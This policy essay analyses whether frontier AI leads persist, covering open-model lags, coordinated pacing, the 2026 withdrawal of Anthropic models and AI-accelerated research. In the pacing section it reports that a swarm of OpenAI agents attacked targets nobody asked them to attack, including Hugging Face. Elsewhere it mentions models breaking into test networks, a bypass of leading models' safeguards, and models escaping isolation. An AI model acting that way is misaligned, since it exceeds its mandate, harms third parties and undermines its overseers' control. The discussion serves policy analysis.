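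A different experiment also found slow progress at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public recipes and data chosen to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency improved by 1.57 times a year, and better data contributed about three times as much as better recipes. They suspect that selecting data carefully matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost any data. If so, some kinds of progress help small developers more than large ones, and the overall bias towards scale is weaker than the Transformer's history suggests.

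Slower progress for small developers would delay convergence considerably. Suppose the effective compute of the fixed-budget developer in the illustration grows 2.2-fold a year (1.57-fold from better methods and 1.4-fold from better chips), while the leader's still grows 12-fold. The gap in loss then peaks at 0.40 instead of 0.21, and takes about 19 years instead of ten to fall to 0.10. After ten years the leader can do tasks 14 times as long as the fixed-budget developer can, instead of 5.4 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme version, in which a better algorithm brings no benefit until a developer has enough compute to use it. A developer with a fixed budget would then eventually gain only from cheaper chips.

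The rate of shared progress is highly uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods, including post-training, cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. If everyone shares equally in this progress and hardware contributes another factor of 1.4 a year, the gap in loss after ten years is 0.17 at the bottom of that range and 0.01 at the best guess. The ratio of task lengths stays at 5.4 in both cases because equal progress cancels out of it.

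Secrecy has a similar effect to bias towards scale. Pilz and colleagues observed that OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. The field still shares so much largely because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish their methods. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secret methods would slow convergence, but note that on a bounded measure, convergence still happens eventually unless the small developer's progress stops entirely. They are right, but this is less reassuring if convergence takes several decades.

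### How long spending can keep growing

The gap in task length keeps growing only while the leader's spending grows faster than the other developer's, and spending can't triple every year for long. If OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute spending for 2026 tripled every year, it would be about as large as today's world economy after seven years. No company could follow the illustration's ten-year row from here, so that row only shows how the formula behaves.

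If the leader tripled its spending for five years and then held it steady, its advantage in task length over the fixed-budget developer would stop growing at 2.3 times. The gap in loss after ten years would be 0.07 instead of 0.10. Fogelson and colleagues prove that their classification of measures still holds if both developers' compute grows as a power of time, like t² and t³, instead of exponentially. The gap on a bounded measure still closes, but it takes longer.

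A slowdown in compute growth would also hold back the leaders. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the length of tasks that AI can do as a power of effective compute. They checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used similar methods at several sizes. Task length rose with compute roughly as predicted, though it levelled off slightly among the largest models. Using OpenAI's plans, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028, they project that a model able to finish month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, four years later than the past trend suggests.

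This forecast assumes that experiments, and therefore compute, limit the discovery of better methods. If AI systems could find much better methods without more compute, a leader could keep pulling ahead after its spending levelled off. That would support something close to the original dominance claim. The MIT group's results don't rule this out, because the group takes the growth rates as given.

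### When being slightly better is enough

The theory measures how much better one model is than another, but some rewards depend only on which is best. If a government gives a contract to the model with the highest score, a developer that leads by a tenth of a point wins the whole contract. Fogelson and colleagues say their framework can't describe such cases. Even on a bounded measure, the developer with more compute is always slightly ahead, so it could keep winning after the gap became too small for an ordinary user to notice.

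In financial trading, for example, a trader who is marginally faster can take most of the profit. Pilz and colleagues add lawsuits and competition for people's attention as examples. They also describe leaders that stay dominant after losing their technical advantage, for instance because customers have built their work around one company's products. Followers in such markets could match the leaders' models without displacing them.

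Conflict between AI systems resembles the match between the phone and the supercomputer. A program that attacks computer networks may need only a fixed level of skill to break into a badly defended one, and followers will reach that level. Against a defender who uses a stronger model, success depends on relative skill, and the leader's advantage could last as long as its advantage in compute.

### Learning from more than human text

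The argument about loss also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, so they have less left to learn as they approach the floor. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which can teach a model things that no person has written down. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model holds for this kind of training.

The general result about ceilings does not depend on text, so it still holds for any skill with a maximum score. Only the number of valuable skills with a maximum changes. Checking an invoice has one, since nobody can do better than getting it right. Scientific research has no obvious ceiling, because a better researcher can always move on to a harder problem. If most of the value of AI comes from work like research, the leaders' spending will keep giving them an advantage. If it comes from ordinary office work, the advantage should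 fade as cheaper models become good enough.

The gap may also close too late for the long-run result to be useful. On a measure with a maximum score, a gap that eventually closes must first widen, and it closes later on harder tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the leader keeps its advantage longer when a task requires five correct answers in a row instead of one. In the METR-based projection, the gap on four-hour tasks is still widening in December 2026 and does not peak for another year. For the next few years, then, the leaders' advantage could look permanent even on skills with a ceiling.

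## Whether a lead of a few months still matters

People who agree that a small group of companies leads by about six months still disagree about whether the lead matters. Six months is too short to replace the old computers in a country's hospitals, but one company might win outright in that time if AI research speeds up sharply. Each plan for using a lead relies on different parts of the idea that only a few projects would build advanced AI.

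| Strategy | Claims it needs | Claims it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Repair defences before a dangerous capability spreads | Lead, for as long as the repairs take, and containment until then | Entry, coordination, dominance |
| Keep a capability from outsiders for good | Containment by every developer that reaches it, which is realistic only if entry also holds | Lead, dominance |
| Slow down American companies only | Coordination among them, and a lead over everyone else that covers the delay | Dominance |
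| Slow down all leading developers, including Chinese ones | Entry and coordination | Lead, dominance |
| Use AI research to pull ahead for good | Lead, containment and dominance | Coordination |
| Merge the Western projects into one | Entry, at least in the West, and containment | Dominance |

### Time to prepare

Some capabilities become dangerous once they pass a threshold. A model that can break into a hospital's network can do so even if other people have better models. For a capability like this, the lead is only the time between the first model that can do the damage and the first such model that anyone can download.

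Claude Mythos Preview first completed the attack on UK AISI's small test network in April 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, AISI's figure for security skills, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November. The 93-day lag that Raschka measured across all subjects in December would put the date in July.

Kimi K3 completed the attack in July, but in only one of ten attempts. Later evidence is indirect, but the scores of GLM-5.3 and October's K3.1 Pro on other security tests suggest that open models could complete the attack regularly by November. Defenders therefore had about three months before anyone could download a model that sometimes succeeded, and perhaps six months before they faced one that usually did.

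A software company can fix a flaw in three months, but its customers then have to install the fix, and many are slow to do so. The test network has no active defenders, so it probably resembles the networks of the slowest organisations more than those of a bank. The time also helps only if the leading company tells defenders what its model can do. A company that keeps a model secret for four months has a longer lead, but outsiders get no more time to prepare.

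The next such period has already begun. AISI reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models could break into Zero Energy, its much harder network. If open models follow four to seven months later, one would be able to do the same between April and July 2027, or somewhat earlier if the lag is counted from the OpenAI models' release. This forecast is uncertain because followers may take longer to match such a large jump.

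The leaders may keep some advantage after a capability has spread, because defenders can use AI too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, enough to run several AI defenders for every AI attacker that China could field. This is more reassuring about a conflict between the two governments than about a criminal with a downloaded model, who can search for an undefended network.

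CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects China to reach advanced AI within a few years whatever the United States does. If so, keeping a capability from a rival state also only delays that state, though for longer than the measured lags suggest.

### Slowing down together

The second use of a lead is pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on the technical and legal tools needed for pacing, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

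Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up AI development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

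He proposed three steps, not necessarily in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

According to Parekh (2026), *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Amodei prefers checkpoints based on capability to limits on training compute, which he thinks companies could more easily get around. Under these checkpoints, a model able to escape common forms of isolation would need certified safety properties before release. Of the possible agreements with China, he considers a ban on AI for biological weapons feasible, a speed limit on self-improving AI barely possible, and a full pause unlikely any time soon.

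The number of developers that would have to agree depends on how many can build advanced AI, and Amodei's description of that group has changed. In a ChinaTalk interview after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, he counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company at or near the frontier. In November 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". A private agreement gets harder to maintain as the number grows, but a law can bind every company in a country. The essay proposes laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

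Others think a short slowdown needs very few participants. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could slow down for a month without risking the American lead. Figures in a reply support this. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on the ECI, a score that GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded six months earlier, on 23 April.

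But the three companies also have American competitors. Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, says that if even one major developer refuses to join, almost as much risk remains. This challenges the coordination claim, because SpaceXAI and Meta have enough compute to keep going. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht adds that companies would have to define a slower pace, find a way to check compliance and get the government to remove legal barriers. President Trump has shown no interest in removing them. Singer notes that Beijing dismissed the idea of a slowdown as fearmongering, but he thinks Beijing may reconsider if Chinese models show signs of catastrophic risk.

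In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but does not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because governments force them to. Karpf also argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the Anthropic employee at the next desk earns will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If Karpf is right, a small group of companies can agree more easily but can also more easily shape the rules to suit itself.

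Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that another part of Anthropic's strategy, trying to stay among the leaders so that others will copy its safety practices, also gives others a reason to race. Mowshowitz still agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

### How much delay a lead can pay for

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view, from the September essay, that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Yet Amodei also writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger. If the lead is six months, the other 6–18 months would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead, which Amodei wants to create by denying China advanced chips and stopping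 distillation and the theft of weights.

Critics disagree about whether even a limited slowdown is wise. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) objects that the plan would benefit China. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), Hal Brands thinks America can slow down without losing its lead but should make sure that China slows down too. Bauschard asks what the lead would be in, since a country could have the best model while its rival has more robots, more factories or better defences against hacking. A very large American lead might also frighten Beijing into acting, for instance against Taiwan, before the lead became permanent.

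In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that people should ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. They say China's own compute, researchers and data would remain, while its other sources of progress come from the United States: distillation, smuggled chips, stolen secrets, purchased training environments and the use of American models in research.

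Suppose American companies are six months ahead and cut their speed in half, so that they make six months' worth of normal progress in a year. If Chinese companies do not depend on them at all, the Chinese companies make a full year's progress in that time and catch up. The slowdown has then delayed the Americans by six months, which is as long as their original lead.

Now suppose that half of Chinese progress comes from American companies and slows in step with theirs. Chinese companies then make nine months' progress a year, so the gap shrinks by only three months a year and lasts two years. By then the Americans are a year behind their original schedule. In general, the delay the leaders can accumulate before losing their lead is the initial lead divided by the share of followers' progress that does not depend on the leaders. This delay is the same whether the leaders slow down a little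 for a long time or a lot for a short time.

| Share of followers' progress that is independent | Delay from a 4-month lead | From a 6-month lead | From an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 75% | 5 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 25% | 16 months | 24 months | 32 months |

Amodei's year or two is therefore possible with a six-month lead if between a quarter and a half of Chinese progress is independent. Nobody knows the true share. The calculation may also overstate the time available for pacing, because followers could keep learning for a while from American models already on sale. Progress made with smuggled chips counts as independent, even though the chips come from abroad, because they keep working when American companies slow down.

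Parrack's estimate allows a rough guess at how long a leader could delay. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The advantage in speed is smaller because doubling the number of researchers and experiments less than doubles progress. On this estimate, a Chinese company relying on its own work would move at only about 53% of the American speed, yet the lag has stayed roughly steady. If copying explains the whole difference, an American company with a six-month lead could delay for about 11 months before the Chinese company caught up. But Chinese companies might instead be more efficient than Parrack assumes and rely less on copying, in which case the delay would have to be shorter.

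Parrack concludes that the United States can pace its AI research to China's without giving up its important lead, which is in compute and would take China years to match. American companies could cap the compute they use for research and use the rest to run AI for customers and the military. If China put half its compute into research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over as China. Pacing might also delay companies less than it seems to, since failed training runs, emergency pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

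This argument depends on export controls and, as Parrack acknowledges, on stopping China from copying or stealing the results. Anthropic likewise says that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid wasting it.

American companies could also slow their releases more than their development. *America First* (2026) suggests that if foreign developers rely heavily on public American models, an agreement among American companies might slow the frontier and preserve their lead. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. The drawback of slower releases is that outsiders would know less about what the most capable systems could do.

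Pacing by American companies alone does little for containment if followers are independent. Suppose a dangerous capability would normally reach the public six months after the leaders build it. If the leaders delay building it by four months and the followers don't slow down, the public still gets it on the same date, but defenders have two months' warning instead of six. The delay gives the leaders more time to make their own systems safe, which was Amodei's main purpose, but it leaves less time to prepare for everyone else's.

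### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government has already shown that it can stop a closed model quickly. In June 2026, it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's best models at the time. Anthropic suspended both for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). Parekh says that the suspension lasted twenty days and that the government then restricted OpenAI's models too.

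One order to one company cut off every customer, which would have been impossible with open-weight models. So when only a few companies control the best models, a government can act within days, even if the companies have not agreed to anything.

The order removed only two models from the market. Anyone could still download and run DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July. Parekh says the government acted on a report of a way around the two models' safeguards, which outside experts said applied to every leading model. If they were right, the order left the same weakness in the other leading models. Taking a model off the market also does not stop its developer from working on the next one.

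scaling01 counts 37 days between the launches of Fable 5 and K3. Fable 5 was withdrawn for twenty of them, so Moonshot AI could have collected its answers on only about 17 days. That makes it even less likely that those answers contributed much to K3. The withdrawal was too short to show any effect on the lag.

The episode therefore supports the coordination claim only for American companies. It shows that the US government can enforce a slowdown on the companies that currently lead, but not that the slowdown would last once followers caught up.

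### When AI speeds up AI research

The dominance claim depends on what happens when AI does much of the work of improving AI. Amodei dates the start of the resulting acceleration to about the summer of 2026. In September, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In November, METR published an assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic, and tilmanr and Schaeffer count that assessment among the recent updates suggesting that critical capabilities might arrive sooner than people had thought.

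If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 35% faster. The true gain could be smaller, because experiments still have to run, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Anthropic's estimate is more striking for how fast the share grew in six months.

Faster research does not automatically lengthen a lead. Suppose research becomes ten times as fast once a company's models reach a certain level, and the leader gets there six months before its rival. In those six months, the leader makes progress that would previously have taken five years. The rival then reaches the same level and speeds up in the same way, so it stays six months behind, but six months now covers a much larger difference in capability. To dominate, the leader would have to do something decisive within those six months, such as disabling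 its rival's computers, or have some further advantage that makes the lag grow.

More compute could be that advantage. Parrack estimates that a Chinese company that received no help from American models would fall almost six months further behind each year. Compute matters more as AI takes over more of the research, because it can run additional AI researchers as well as experiments. The AI Futures Project uses this argument to defend its scenario *AI 2027*, in which China steals American secrets and finished models but stays three to six months behind for most of the period through 2028 because it lacks the chips to make full use of them.

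Copying shrinks a lead. A thief who takes a model's weights gains months of progress in a day, and Parrack warns that leading American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state. A stolen model could also speed up the thief's own research. But the thief would still have fewer chips to run it on, so theft might close the gap only temporarily.

If progress depends on large experiments, thousands of additional AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips, and the explosive growth that Bostrom imagined may not happen. The companies with the most chips would keep their advantage, but it would grow slowly enough for others to respond. If AI researchers can find better methods without many experiments, growth could be much faster, but a rival with fewer chips could benefit too.

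Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that the race has a point at which one side wins. It argues that advanced AI will keep changing and that competitors can and will reproduce it, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons after four years. The comparison supports the view that being first does not guarantee lasting control. It is weaker evidence about self-improving AI, because having atomic bombs did not make America much faster at developing better ones.

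So far, rivals have kept matching the leaders within months. But AI was doing less than 1% of the research in February, so it has had little time to change that, and the dominance claim remains open. A better test would be whether the lag grows over the next year or two as AI takes over more research, especially between companies with very different amounts of compute.

### One project or several

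Forethought's 2024 research note on merging the Western AI projects found that a merger would not clearly make the race to build advanced AI less dangerous. A single project would have no Western competitors to beat, so it might take more care. But its teams could still race each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competitors also improve safety in some ways, such as by examining each other's systems and publishing safety research to look more responsible.

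The effect on the race with China is even less clear. Merging would pool the participants' compute. The relationship behind Parrack's estimate implies that a project combining three equal companies would do research about 1.8 times as fast as each had alone. A larger lead would let the project slow down later, at the most dangerous stage. But a government project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own projects. Pausing would also be politically difficult for a project created to beat China.

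Merging projects involves a similar trade-off for security. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would be a single, much more valuable target. Forethought thinks merging would probably do more to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and the motive to try harder.

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems to the rest of the world, and it would be closer to the government. Fewer outside experts would be able to notice if someone trained its models to be secretly loyal to a small group. Rules could require the project to share access and accept oversight, but the people who controlled it could later abandon those rules.

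The main argument on the other side is that each additional project is another chance for someone to build a dangerous system. Suppose every project has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the chances are independent, the risk of at least one disaster is 5% with one project, 23% with five and 40% with ten. A single project could then be four times as dangerous as each of the five, with a 20% chance of disaster, and still be safer than the five together.

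Independence is a strong assumption. Amodei writes that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened across the industry, which suggests that the companies' systems share some flaws. If all five projects would fail for the same reason, five are little riskier than one. The 5% could also change. Racing may raise it, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and scrutiny by competitors may lower it. Other projects' systems could also help contain one that went wrong.

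The spread of AI has made merging AI projects less useful than it looked in 2024. A merger of the leading American companies would leave out Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers, which are now only months behind. Once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the number of chances for disaster depends on how many people run and modify it, even if only one company could have built it.
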